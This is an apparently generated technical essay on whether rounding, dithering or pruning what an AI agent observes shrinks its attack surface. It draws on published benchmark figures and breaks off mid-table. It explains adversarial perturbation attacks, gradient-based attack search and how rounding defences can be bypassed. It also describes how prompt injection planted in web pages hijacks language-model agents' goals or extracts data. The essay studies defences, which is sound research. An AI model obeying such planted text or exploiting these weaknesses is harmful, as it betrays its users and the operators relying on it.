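# Does coarsening what an AI agent observes make it harder to attack?

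## What coarsening is, and when an attack surface shrinks

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly receives information about its surroundings and chooses an action, which affects what it receives next. The information it receives at each step is called its observation. A warehouse robot reads its cameras and joint sensors and moves an arm. An assistant built on a language model (a program that generates text, and here also issues commands) opens a web page and decides which link to follow or which email to send. Much of the relevant research concerns image classifiers, which take in one picture and output one label rather than acting repeatedly. Their weaknesses carry over to agents, because agents trained by trial and error usually rely on the same kind of neural network and, according to the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), are similarly sensitive to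 small changes in what they perceive.

An attacker who can alter an agent's observations can often steer its actions. One proposed remedy is coarsening, which means passing each observation through a many-to-one map, T, before the agent sees it, so that some different raw observations come out the same. If T rounds to whole numbers, 3.1 and 3.3 both become 3, so an attacker who turns one into the other doesn't change what the agent sees. A cell is the set of all raw observations that T maps to the same value. In this example, the numbers from 2.5 up to 3.5 form one cell. Saving an image in a different lossless format merges no observations, so it doesn't provide this protection.

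The simplest kind of coarsening is rounding numbers, so that a temperature of 21.37 degrees becomes 21. Compressing or blurring acts on many values together. A median filter, for instance, replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, which removes a lone white speck. Coarsening can also drop parts of the input, as when a program strips the hidden comments from a web page before an assistant reads it. The most drastic kind reduces text to fixed types. For example, the agent might receive only a whole number from one to five in place of a 300-word hotel review.

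Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) argued in *Feature Squeezing* that input spaces are often far larger than the task needs, which gives an attacker extra opportunities. Merging many inputs into one should remove some of them. In their experiment on handwritten digits, reducing each pixel from 256 shades of grey to black or white lowered a classifier's accuracy only from 99.43% to 99.33%, which supports the claim that the input space was larger than necessary.

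Merging can go too far. In *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) imagine single-pixel images in which one class has a brightness near 0.6 and the other near 1. Rounding to 0 or 1 turns both classes into 1, so they can no longer be told apart. An agent that always receives the same value is immune to any attack on its observations, but it is also useless. Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026) therefore require models to be correct as well as robust in *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, which studies models that predict how a robot's surroundings will respond to its actions. The competence cost is the performance that an agent loses to coarsening when no attacker is present.

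### Attackers who shift numbers and attackers who write text

Most published attacks on classifiers and control agents make small numerical changes. Rathbun and colleagues describe the version that fits a robot, in which the attacker alters what the agent sees but not the world itself, and may change no pixel by more than ε, the attacker's budget. For images with brightness from 0 to 255, *Defensive Quantization* (Lin, Gan and Han, 2019) gives ε = 8 as a common choice, small enough that people hardly notice the change. Other sensors have no such convention. The budgets in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) apply to each reading in its raw units, so they differ between environments. The attacker in that paper needs only recordings of the task going safely, with no access to the controller's internals.

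The usual score for a classifier facing this attacker is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that it still labels correctly under attack. Chen and colleagues count a picture x with true label y as a success only if F(T(z)) = y for every z within distance ε of x, where F is a classifier that sees only the coarsened picture T(z). Nobody can try every z, so experimenters report accuracy under the attacks they ran, which can only equal or overstate the true robust accuracy. Closing that gap requires a certificate, a proof that no attack within the budget can change the result on a given input.

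Prompt injection is text that an attacker plants in material a language-model agent reads, to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in which such an agent works. The agent takes instructions from its developer and its user, may look up stored documents, may reason about what to do next, and issues a command to a tool such as a browser. The tool's output then joins everything else in one running text, and the loop starts again. The agent is supposed to obey its developer and user, but anyone could have written the web page it reads. Since the model processes the whole text as a single sequence, with no enforced boundary between trusted and untrusted parts, it can treat a sentence on the page as an instruction to follow. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected,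 30 covered attacks meant to corrupt what the system does, mostly by hijacking its goal or its actions, and four covered attacks meant to obtain confidential data.

Distance is a poor way to limit this attacker, because the owner of a page can add ten paragraphs as easily as one sentence. The practical limit is which pages, messages or fields the attacker can write to. Researchers measure the outcome as attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that reach the attacker's goal. A low rate is as suspect as a high measured robust accuracy. An automated search produced the planted text in 14 of the 37 papers, but Wang and colleagues found that defenders still test mainly against handwritten templates.

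### What an "attack surface" counts

In computer security, a system's attack surface is the set of opportunities it offers an attacker. In *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface*, Howard (2003) of Microsoft proposed measuring it by listing the features of a product that an attacker might try, such as open network connections and services that run by default, and weighting each from 0.1 to 1.0 by the severity of the threat. Windows 2000 scored 348.9 and Windows Server 2003 scored 173.9. Howard warned that the score measures exposure, not whether the code behind each feature has flaws, and that a vendor can lower it artificially by routing many functions through one entry point.

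In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing later sorted the opportunities into three dimensions (the resources an attacker targets or uses, the channels leading to them, and the access rights on them) and restricted the measure to comparisons between similar systems. Further refinements count only the resources that an attacker can use to cause damage. NIST, the US standards agency, defines an *attack surface* as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. In *Attack Surface Definitions*, Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues (2018) reviewed 644 works containing the phrase and found that 71% neither defined it nor cited a definition.

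For an agent with coarsened observations, that vagueness hides a real disagreement, because the phrase could refer to any of three quantities.

The number of entry points is closest to Howard's count. Removing a sensor or refusing to read web pages from strangers reduces this number, but rounding a camera image does not, because the camera still takes in input from the world.

The reachable set is the set of all coarsened observations that an attacker with a given budget or access can cause the agent to see. For the attacker who shifts numbers, it is R(x) = {T(z) : ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε}, the set of results from coarsening every raw observation within the budget. T gives one output per input, so R(x) can never have more members than the set of raw observations it came from, and it usually has far fewer.

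The worst action is the most harmful thing the attacker can make the agent do. It depends on how the agent responds to each member of the reachable set and on what powers the agent has. Howard's *Attack Surface* treats reducing damage as a separate goal from reducing exposure. It gives the example of a flaw in some reporting software that let attackers read and delete files. Where the software ran under a low-privilege account, the same flaw let them only read files.

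Shrinking the reachable set does not necessarily make the worst action milder, because the size of the set does not determine which members remain. Suppose an assistant handles a company's bills, and a coarsening step reduces each supplier's web page to a yes or no answer to whether a payment is due. The reachable set falls from every text the attacker could write to two values. If the assistant pays whenever the answer is yes, an attacker who controls the page and wants that payment only needs to produce a yes. Removing the assistant's power to pay would prevent this harm without changing the reachable set.

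Coarsening can also help an attacker by letting them produce an observation they couldn't produce before. Xu and colleagues give the example of a picture in which every pixel is grey, at 0.49 or 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. A person or an agent looking at the raw image would see a grey rectangle, but after rounding to black or white, the agent sees whatever black-and-white picture the attacker chose. Xu and colleagues never proposed rounding alone as a defence, and they add that their full system, which compares a model's answers on the raw and rounded images, would easily catch this trick.

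In one case, the reachable set alone determines the attacker's influence. If R(x) has a single member, the agent sees what it would have seen without an attack, so the attacker cannot influence its action.

### One reading, rounded to a whole number

A single sensor can produce both outcomes. Suppose T rounds each reading to the nearest whole number, and the attacker can shift a reading by at most ε = 0.1.

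Suppose an attacker can shift a reading by up to 0.1 before it is rounded to the nearest whole number. If the true reading is 3.2, the attacker can produce any value from 3.1 to 3.3, but all of these round to 3, so the attack fails. If the true reading is 3.48, the attacker can produce any value from 3.38 to 3.58. Rounding reduces that range to two values, 3 and 4, but it also turns a shift of 0.1 into a shift of 1 when the attacker pushes the reading from 3.48 to 3.58.

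The exposed readings are those within 0.1 of a boundary, such as those between 3.4 and 3.6 for the boundary at 3.5. That stretch takes up 0.2 of each whole unit, so if readings are spread evenly, one in five is exposed. More generally, with cells of width w, the exposed share is 2ε/w, provided ε is no more than half of w. Wider cells expose fewer readings, but each exposed reading then jumps by the full width. These effects cancel, so the largest shift the attacker can cause, averaged over evenly spread readings, is (2ε/w) × w = 2ε, whatever the cell width. Without rounding, it is ε. Rounding therefore doubles the average shift and confines it to a minority of readings.

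Whether this helps depends on the system that uses the readings. A controller that responds in proportion to its input may tolerate an error of 0.1 every time but fail badly on an error of 1. A neural network whose answer can change completely after a tiny, well-chosen change to its input may benefit a lot from having four in five readings stay fixed, although with many readings at once, some will nearly always be close to a boundary.

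The spacing of the readings matters as much as the width of the cells. Rathbun and colleagues build their cells around the observations that the environment produces. If these observations are all at least ε₀ apart, an attacker with a budget below ε₀/2 cannot push one out of its cell. A sensor that reports only whole numbers has ε₀ = 1, so a budget of 0.1 is too small to change the cell. Readings spread evenly over a continuous range have no such gaps, so some will fall close to a boundary wherever the boundaries are placed.

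Lin and colleagues measured a similar reversal inside a neural network. They attacked 128 small photographs with budgets from 1 to 8 on the 255-point brightness scale, then compared the output of the network's first layer on the clean and attacked versions, with and without rounding that output to eight levels. At small budgets, rounding brought the two versions closer together. Above a budget of 3, it drove them further apart because the disturbance began to push values into neighbouring cells. The effect on the final answer can be large. A network that rounded its internal signals to 16 levels scored 93.9% on clean images, against 94.8% at full precision, but only 19.0% under attack, against 39.3%. These networks round at many layers, after the disturbance has had a chance to grow, so the figures do not transfer to an agent that rounds only its observations, although the same mechanism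 applies.

### How attackers search for a harmful input

With one sensor, an attacker can try 3.58. A picture has thousands of pixels, which allow too many combinations to try, so most attacks on image models follow a gradient. The attacker needs a loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets more wrong. The attacker keeps the model fixed and changes the picture to raise the loss, whereas training changes the model to lower it. The gradient gives the direction in which a slight change to each pixel raises the loss, and how steeply the loss rises.

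Projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test, repeats one small move:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)))

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, and α is the step size. The attack starts from a random point within the budget, moves every pixel by α in whichever direction raises the loss, and then applies Π, which moves any pixel changed by more than ε back to that limit. Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test pictures. The final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that other methods using only gradients would rarely find a much higher loss. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack.

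This procedure needs a nonzero gradient, but a rounding function is flat except for sudden jumps at its boundaries. At 3.48, a nudge of a thousandth leaves the rounded value at 3, so the loss doesn't change and the gradient is exactly zero. A search that starts there never moves, even though a harmful value lies 0.02 away. If the attack fails on a rounded model for this reason, an evaluator will record a high robust accuracy that may be far from the true one. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) call such gradients "shattered" and show that an attacker who knows about the rounding can substitute a usable gradient.

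## Finding out what the agent needs to see

Rounding can stall an attacker's search, but it also discards information the agent might have used. Deciding what to discard requires estimating how useful each part of the observation is to the agent, both when nobody interferes and when an attacker can write to that part.

### Why a coarser signal never helps an ideal decision-maker

Decision theory settles the case without an attacker. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) considered someone who must choose an action without knowing the state of the world, but who first sees a signal whose probabilities depend on that state. Suppose a fixed procedure, such as rounding or adding random noise, turns this signal into another. Blackwell proved that the original signal is at least as good as the processed one, whatever the available actions and their payoffs, because someone who has the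 original can always apply the procedure and act on the result.

A coarsening map T is a procedure of this kind, so for an ideal decision-maker the competence cost may be zero but is never negative. Its size depends on which states T merges. Suppose a delivery robot must turn left in one state and right in another, the two states are equally likely, and a correct turn scores 1 while a wrong one scores 0. A robot that can tell the states apart scores 1 every time, but if T merges them, every possible rule scores 0.5 on average. If both states required a left turn, merging them would not lower the score. If they require opposite turns but one of them occurs nine times in ten, the robot can always make the turn that suits the more common state, and it loses only 0.1 on average.

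The converse of the theorem also holds. If one signal is at least as good as another for every decision problem, then some procedure turns the first into the second. Blackwell proved this in 1951 for two possible states, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) gives a more general proof. By this result, if neither of two coarsened signals can be turned into the other, neither is better for every task. For example, nobody can compute a sharp black-and-white photograph from a blurred colour one, or the reverse. A robot that sorts ripe fruit from unripe needs the colour, and one that reads labels needs the sharpness, so choosing between the photographs requires knowing the task.

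### What merging states costs over many steps

An agent acts repeatedly, so a bad choice now can also spoil its later options. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) bound the total damage in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*. They assume a task with finitely many states and actions and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1, so no agent can collect more than 1/(1 − γ) in total.

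Let Q(s, a) be the expected total from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. Suppose T merges states only if, for every action, their Q values differ by at most δ. Then for every starting state s,

V*(s) − V_T(s) ≤ 2δ / (1 − γ)²

Here V*(s) is the expected total for the best possible agent with full observations, and V_T(s) is the expected total for an agent that sees only the merged states and follows the best plan for the merged version of the task.

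The proof first shows that Q values computed in the merged task are off by at most δ/(1 − γ). An agent that compares two actions using these values can misjudge each by that amount, so the action it picks may be worse than the best one by up to twice that amount. Adding up this loss over every step, with discounting, gives the other factor of 1/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, an agent can earn at most 10, and merging states whose Q values differ by 0.01 loses at most 2 of that. With γ = 0.99, the maximum rises to 100, but the bound for the same δ rises to 200, so it is useless. For an agent that plans this far ahead, the bound is informative only if the merged states' Q values differ by less than 0.005 on a scale that runs to 100. If δ is zero, merging loses nothing, a result Abel and colleagues credit to earlier work by Li, Walsh and Littman.

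Checking δ is also difficult, because Q describes optimal behaviour and a designer who knew it would already have solved the task. Abel and colleagues propose instead merging states that have similar immediate rewards and similar chances of leading to each next state. A designer can check these similarities from a model of the task, but the bound is looser and grows with the number of states.

For sensor readings, which usually vary continuously, Kara, Saldi and Yüksel (2021) proved a bound proportional to the width of the widest cell in *Q-Learning for MDPs with General Spaces*. They assume that readings stay within a limited range and that nearby readings lead to similar penalties and similar futures. A robot beside a cliff edge breaks the second assumption, because a centimetre may decide whether it falls. Narrower cells give a smaller bound where the assumptions hold, but they also expose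 more readings to an attacker, so the designer has to trade accuracy against exposure.

Rounding also makes memory more useful. If a position sensor twice reports 3, the agent can't tell whether it has moved from 2.6 to 3.4 or stood still, but an earlier reading of 2 would suggest that it is moving upwards. Kara and colleagues note that a learning agent can do better if it receives a window of recent observations and actions instead of only the latest reading. Kara and Yüksel (2025) point out in *Quantizer Design for Finite Model Approximations, Model Learning, and Quantized Q-Learning* that what an agent learns about a cell by trial and error depends on which states inside the cell it visited while exploring. Cells that suit a planner with a complete model may therefore suit a learner less well.

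### When ignoring a signal beats using it

Blackwell's theorem assumes that the signal's probabilities are fixed, but an attacker can change them in response to how the agent uses the signal.

Suppose an agent must decide which of two equally likely states it is in, and a signal identifies the right one 95% of the time. An attacker gains control of the signal with probability q and then always makes it wrong. An agent that follows the signal is right with probability 0.95(1 − q), while one that ignores it and guesses is right half the time. Guessing is better once q exceeds 1 − 0.5/0.95, or about 0.47.

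Doing the opposite of what the signal indicates beats guessing only while the attacker keeps falsifying the signal. At q = 0.6, the signal is right only 38% of the time, so an agent that reverses it is right 62% of the time. But an attacker who notices the reversal can start making the signal correct, and the agent will then be right only 2% of the time. Guessing succeeds half the time whatever the attacker does, and when q is above 0.47, no way of using the signal guarantees more.

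The threshold falls sharply when mistakes do a lot of harm. Suppose a right action scores 1, a wrong one scores -9, and doing nothing scores 0. Following the signal is then worthwhile only if it is right more than 90% of the time, so the agent should ignore it once q exceeds about 0.05. A web page field that strangers can edit might be worth reading for an agent that recommends films but not for one that transfers money.

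Ignoring a signal amounts to coarsening it into a single cell. To decide whether to do that, an operator needs to know who can write to each part of the observation and how much the agent relies on that part. It is often easy to find out who can write to it. But nobody can write down the Q values for a language-model agent, so the operator has to run experiments to measure how much the agent relies on each part.

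### Removing page elements until the agent fails

Web agents suit such experiments because most of what they receive is irrelevant to the task. An agent usually receives a page as HTML, the code a browser uses to display it. On WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks such as ordering equipment and filtering lists, a single page can be 40,000 to 500,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process).

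Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents*, looked for what they call the minimal failure set, the smallest set of page elements whose removal makes the agent fail. They used WorkArena and WebLinx, a benchmark that scores one action at a time. Their unit is smaller than a whole button or link. A button's text, its type and each of its attributes count separately. The procedure went as follows:

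1. Three language models attempted 33 tasks from WorkArena and 300 from WebLinx. At each step, the model listed the elements that were relevant to its action.
2. The researchers took a step from a successful attempt, deleted every listed element from the page and let the agent continue. If it failed in two separate runs, the deleted elements became a candidate set, which had six or seven members on average.
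3. They put groups of these elements back and checked whether the agent still failed. If it did, that group was unnecessary to the failure, and they continued with the remaining elements in smaller groups.
4. They stopped when putting back any single remaining element would end the failure.

On WorkArena, running every trial to the end would have taken too long, so in the last two stages the researchers counted a repeat of the same wrong action as a failure.

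The final sets averaged 1.93 elements on WorkArena and 1.50 on WebLinx, and most contained just one. The researchers deleted elements from an otherwise complete page, so a set with one member shows that the agent needed that element, but not that the element would have been enough on its own. In a set with several members, the elements act as substitutes, like two links that lead to the same form, because putting back any one of them ends the failure. The averages leave out many easier steps, because only 81 of the 321 steps sampled on WorkArena yielded a candidate set.

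The sets can be used to quickly test any method that shortens pages by selecting elements. Enomoto and colleagues define coverage as the share of minimal failure sets that a method keeps in full, which can be measured without an agent or a live website. They compared coverage with task success for 32 configurations of 11 methods. Using sets from one model at a time, the rank correlation (1 would mean identical rankings) was between 0.66 and 0.71 on WebLinx and higher on WorkArena, between 0.82 and 0.88. Measuring task success for the full WorkArena comparison took 232.4 hours with one agent model, while measuring coverage took 48.2 minutes. Coverage is suited to ranking methods rather than predicting their success rates, and it doesn't apply to methods that summarise or rewrite a page.

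It can also show which kinds of content matter. Deleting all text lowered coverage by 59.5 percentage points on WebLinx and by 30.5 on WorkArena, where agents relied more on attributes such as a field's current value. This is a problem for security because an attacker would normally plant instructions in text, but removing all of it would take away what these agents most often need.

Reduction takes time of its own. Enomoto and colleagues recorded how many seconds each method needed for one page:

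| How the method chooses what to keep | WorkArena | WebLinx |
|---|---:|---:|
| Program optimised to keep at most 20% of the page | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Program optimised to keep at most 60% of the page | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Keyword matching | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Elements that appear in the browser's accessibility tree | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Similarity search, fine-tuned on minimal failure sets | 2.55 | 1.06 |
| Similarity search, without fine-tuning | 2.95 | 1.13 |
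| Similarity search with a query written by a language model | 13.79 | 8.79 |
| Keywords and weights chosen by a language model | 28.32 | 20.14 |
| Elements chosen by a language model that reads the whole page | 105.69 | 78.71 |

The slowest method adapts one from *FocusAgent* (Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan and colleagues, 2025). The original would run faster because it was designed for a much shorter input, the accessibility tree, which is an outline of the page made up mostly of the parts a user can interact with.

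Enomoto and colleagues produced the optimised programs by having a language model repeatedly revise a short piece of code. A version scored a point for each page on which it kept the whole minimal failure set and stayed within the size limit. On WorkArena, the program with the 20% limit cut the time per step from 65.7 to 30.2 seconds, and the agent lost 16% of its original success rate. On WebLinx, the agent ran 3.1 times faster and lost 11%. The loss could be larger on unfamiliar work, because the researchers tested the WorkArena program on the same 33 types of task they used to develop it. The program also keeps any element that shares a word with the task, whoever wrote it, so it selects for relevance rather than trustworthiness.

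The amount of text a method removes is a poor guide to how much it lowers the agent's success rate. Kerboua and colleagues tested the language model GPT-4.1 on 330 WorkArena tasks, and it succeeded on 53.6% of them with unpruned accessibility trees. Selecting passages by keyword or similarity removed about 55% of the text and lowered success to between 42.4% and 45.8%. Having a smaller language model pick the relevant lines removed more text, 61%, but success was 53.2% with the best such model and 43.9% with the worst. They suspect that keyword and similarity searches miss parts of the page that matter to the task but don't resemble its description. A message showing that the previous click had failed would be one example.

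A difference of 0.4 points could easily be noise, because each of these success rates has a standard error of nearly three points. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, 2026) ran each of its web agents three times and reports that success rates had a standard deviation of up to 4.8 points between runs. One run with coarsening and one without would not be enough to detect a loss of two or three points.

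Some text can be removed without depriving the agent of information. Hajimiri and colleagues removed text from the accessibility tree where an element and the elements directly inside it repeated the same words, so the agent still received every word once. This offers no protection, because an attacker's sentence would also still appear once.

### Stronger models lose more from compact pages

By Blackwell's theorem, an ideal decision-maker would never do better with a compact page than with the full page it came from. Language models sometimes do, because they handle long inputs imperfectly. *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara et al., 2026) tested how this depends on the model by giving agents either the accessibility tree, at about 6,700 tokens per step, or HTML with layout information, at about 56,700. The table shows the percentage of 330 WorkArena tasks that some of the models completed.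 "High" and "low" refer to how much reasoning the model could do before acting.

| Model | Accessibility tree | HTML | Change with HTML |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.1, high | 55.8 | 73.3 | +17.5 |
| GPT-5.1, low | 49.1 | 57.9 | +8.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4 | 67.0 | +14.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, high | 45.5 | 56.7 | +11.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, low | 28.5 | 34.5 | +6.0 |
| o3-mini, high | 39.7 | 32.1 | −7.6 |
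| gpt-oss-120b, high | 46.7 | 38.8 | −7.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high | 46.4 | 27.6 | −18.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.2 | 3.6 | −14.6 |

The stronger models did better with the longer HTML input, and most of the weaker ones did worse. Part of the difference came from formatting. When both versions used the same tagged format, GPT-5.1's advantage with HTML shrank from 17.5 points to 13.3. HTML helped mainly with filtering and sorting lists and reading charts, but tended to make form filling worse.

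To find out why, Enomoto and colleagues counted the actions that the browser rejected. With HTML, gpt-oss-20b referred to nonexistent elements far more often, while GPT-5.1's rate barely changed. The stronger models also made fewer clicks that landed on an overlapping element. The HTML showed which elements lay on top of others, so these models may have used that information to avoid blocked clicks. The researchers didn't test this by removing only the layout information.

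In these results, how much competence an agent loses to coarsening depends on the model as well as the kind of coarsening. Replacing HTML with the accessibility tree raised gpt-oss-20b's task completion rate by 18.8 percentage points but lowered that of GPT-5.1 with high reasoning by 17.5. Extra reasoning raised GPT-5.1's success rate by 15.4 points with HTML but by only 6.7 with the tree. An agent restricted to compact pages may therefore keep improving as its model improves, while falling further behind what the same model could do with full pages. An operator who measured no loss with an older model should measure again after an upgrade.

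Other studies report that compact observations help capable agents too. *Region4Web* (2026) describes a method that groups a page's elements by function and gives the agent a short digest of the groups. On WebArena, another benchmark of web tasks, the method shortened observations and raised overall success across a range of models. It starts from the accessibility tree, so these gains show that a better-organised outline can beat a plain one, but they don't show that either would beat full HTML with a strong model. *AgentOccam* reports a gain of 26.6 points on WebArena over similar plain agents, but its developers changed the available actions as well as simplifying what the agent sees.

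Shorter observations may also work better for long tasks. *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents* argues that reading a full page at every step gradually degrades an agent's reasoning, and proposes rereading it only after a sign of change, such as a new URL. The tasks in *Read More, Think More* ended after at most 15 steps, which may be too few for that problem to appear.

An agent with memory can recover some of what compact pages leave out, as it can with rounded sensor readings. When Enomoto and colleagues added accessibility trees from up to nine earlier steps, success rose from 28.5% to 39.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash with little reasoning, partly because the agent repeated fewer actions. For GPT-5.1 with high reasoning, it rose from 55.8% to 58.8%, still far below the 73.3% that the same model achieved with full HTML and no history. With GPT-5.1, sending only the changes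 between steps worked equally well and used about a third of the tokens.

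## Calculating what rounding alone can guarantee

Experiments can measure what an agent loses to coarsening, but proving that it gains robustness requires a certificate. For fixed rounding, a calculation can sometimes provide one. An attack on a raw observation x within budget ε cannot change what the agent observes if every raw observation within ε of x falls in the same rounding cell as x.

Suppose T rounds each coordinate of the observation, such as one joint angle or the brightness of one pixel in one colour, to bins of width w. The condition holds if every coordinate lies more than ε from the nearest bin boundary. It fails if even one coordinate is closer than that, because the attacker can push that coordinate across the boundary.

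As with the single sensor, a coordinate whose values are evenly spread is safe with probability 1 − 2ε/w. If an observation has d such coordinates, all independent, the share of observations that meet the condition is

(1 − 2ε/w)ᵈ

The table gives this share when the budget is a tenth of the bin width.

| Coordinates | Share of observations that no attack can change |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 80% |
| 4 | 41% |
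| 11 | 9% |
| 17 | 2% |
| 3,072 (a colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels) | about 2 × 10⁻²⁹⁸ |

Wider bins don't solve this problem. With only two levels, there is one boundary, and an attacker who can change each value by one step out of 256 can push only the two brightness values next to the boundary across it. But with 3,072 independent and evenly spread values, the chance that none of them is one of those two is only about 3 in 100 billion.

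Real coordinates are rarely independent. If they all rose and fell together, the safe share would stay at 80% however many there were. However the coordinates are related, the safe share is at least 1 − 2dε/w, because the chance that at least one is near a boundary can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. At ε/w = 0.1, that minimum is 20% for four coordinates and zero for five.

Gaps between the possible values can protect thousands of coordinates as well as they protect a single sensor. If every clean value sits at the centre of its bin, rounding removes any change smaller than w/2. *Quantum Parity Representations* (2026) applies this to classifiers whose inputs are all zeros and ones. Rounding restores the original input for any budget below 0.5, and measured accuracy under attack stayed exactly at its clean level up to a budget of 0.3. An agent that reads switches or tick boxes could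 have the same guarantee. Rounding to whole numbers would not undo edits to a digital photograph file, because its values are whole numbers and any edit changes a value by at least one full step.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. An observation near a boundary may still be safe if the model gives the same answer in all the cells the attacker can reach. Proving this requires checking the model's answer for every picture the attacker can produce, and the number of pictures doubles with each value that lies within reach of a boundary. At ε/w = 0.1, about 614 of 3,072 evenly spread values do. Each of these can round to two different values, so the attacker can produce 2⁶¹⁴ different pictures, a 185-digit number.

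### Cells of other shapes

Bins can also be staggered like bricks, so that fewer of them meet at a point. Four tiles meet at each corner of a tiled floor, but only three bricks meet at a corner in a brick wall. *The Geometry of Rounding* (Vander Woude, Dixon and colleagues, 2022) extends the brick pattern to any number of dimensions. In d dimensions, 2ᵈ bins meet at each corner of an ordinary grid. In the paper's arrangement, no point has more than d + 1 bins within w/(2d) of it, and no arrangement of bins of limited volume can lower that number.

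For a robot with four sensors and a budget of w/10, staggering the cells cuts the largest reachable set from 16 values to five, so a designer has fewer actions to check. For the small colour picture, staggering works only for budgets up to w/6,144, which is less than one step of brightness even when each bin is as wide as the whole range.

At larger budgets, a limit applies whatever the shape of the cells. *Geometry of Rounding* (Vander Woude, Dixon and colleagues, 2023) proves that if no cell has a volume above wᵈ, some point has at least (1 + 2ε/w)ᵈ cells within ε of it. At ε/w = 0.1, that is at least three cells in four dimensions, 23 in 17 dimensions, and more than 10²⁴³ for the picture.

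The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which their proof uses, also limits the safe share. The safe part of a cell, enlarged by ε on every side, must still fit inside the cell. So if a cell has volume wᵈ, its safe part has volume at most (w − 2ε)ᵈ, which a cube achieves. For evenly spread observations, raising the guaranteed share above the figures in the table therefore requires larger cells, not differently shaped ones.

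### How a small change becomes a full bin

When the condition fails, many values can jump by a full bin at once. For example, rounding the same small colour picture to eight levels per colour puts neighbouring levels about 36 points apart on the 255-point scale. If the values are evenly spread, an attacker who can change each value by up to 2 points can push about 340 of the 3,072 values across a boundary, and each of these jumps by about 36 points instead of 2. The other values round to the same levels as before. The rounded picture can therefore move about six times as far as the raw one in straight-line distance.

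Rounding therefore replaces many of the attacker's small adjustments with a few large ones, and the attacker can't freely choose which values jump. We can't tell from geometry alone whether the small adjustments or the large ones fool a particular network more easily. Chen and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, using an attack designed to account for the rounding. The second and third columns of the table are calculated for evenly spread values. The remaining columns give the percentage of pictures that the network labelled correctly, either as originally trained or after further training on rounded pictures.

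| Levels per colour | Values the attacker can move | Size of each move | Original, clean | Original, attacked | Retrained, clean | Retrained, attacked |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 256 (no rounding) | 3,072 | up to 2 | 95.0 | 4.2 | – | – |
| 32 | 1,490 | 8 | 94.4 | 4.5 | 94.8 | 6.1 |
| 16 | 720 | 17 | 92.7 | 6.7 | 94.2 | 13.8 |
| 8 | 340 | 36 | 83.7 | 9.1 | 92.3 | 28.1 |
| 2 | 50 | 255 | 38.3 | 18.1 | 80.4 | 46.4 |

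Narrow bins fail because the attacker can still move about half the values, in steps small enough to imitate the original attack. Wide bins leave the attacker fewer values to move, but they discard so much of the picture that the network makes many more mistakes even without an attack. Retraining recovers much of the lost accuracy, but with two levels the retrained network still mislabels more than half the pictures under attack.

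Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) found the same two failures in *Dithering Defense*. They rounded photographs before passing them to DINOv2, a large general-purpose image model, and used an attack budget of 3. Plain rounding to three levels lowered clean accuracy from 94.9% to 85.9%. Under an attack built to survive image processing in general but not adapted to this defence, accuracy was 65.7% with this rounding and 0.4% without it. Rounding to two levels lowered clean accuracy to 61.9%.

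They got better results from dithering, which passes each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbours to preserve the average brightness of an area. With three levels, clean accuracy was 91.7% and accuracy under the same attack was 75.2%. With 20 levels, accuracy under attack was 0.7%. An attack adapted to the dithering lowered accuracy with three levels to 69.3%, but the true robust accuracy may be well below that. One setting of the adapted attack left even an undefended model 91.6% accurate, so the adaptation itself seems to have weakened the attack.

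Dithering also complicates any proof, because checking each pixel's own margin is no longer enough. A change too small to move one pixel into another bin still alters the error passed to the next pixel, which may then cross a bin boundary.

### Five collections of pictures

Chen and colleagues ran the same kind of test on four other collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (grey pictures of clothing), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and ImageNet (larger photographs in about a thousand categories). For each, they tested an ordinary network and one with adversarial training (training on attacked pictures). The accuracies below are percentages under attack. The budgets are on the 255-point scale and differ widely, so the rows are not a ranking.

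| Pictures | Training | Budget | Levels | No rounding | Rounding | Rounding and retraining |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 76.5 | 2 | 0.0 | 75.4 | 80.9 |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 76.5 | 2 | 92.7 | 97.3 | 92.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 25.5 | 2 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 41.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial | 25.5 | 2 | 71.5 | 66.5 | 70.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 2 | 8 | 4.2 | 9.1 | 28.1 |
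| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 8 | 8 | 45.5 | 46.8 | 46.9 |
| GTSRB | Ordinary | 8 | 8 | 7.8 | 18.3 | 18.5 |
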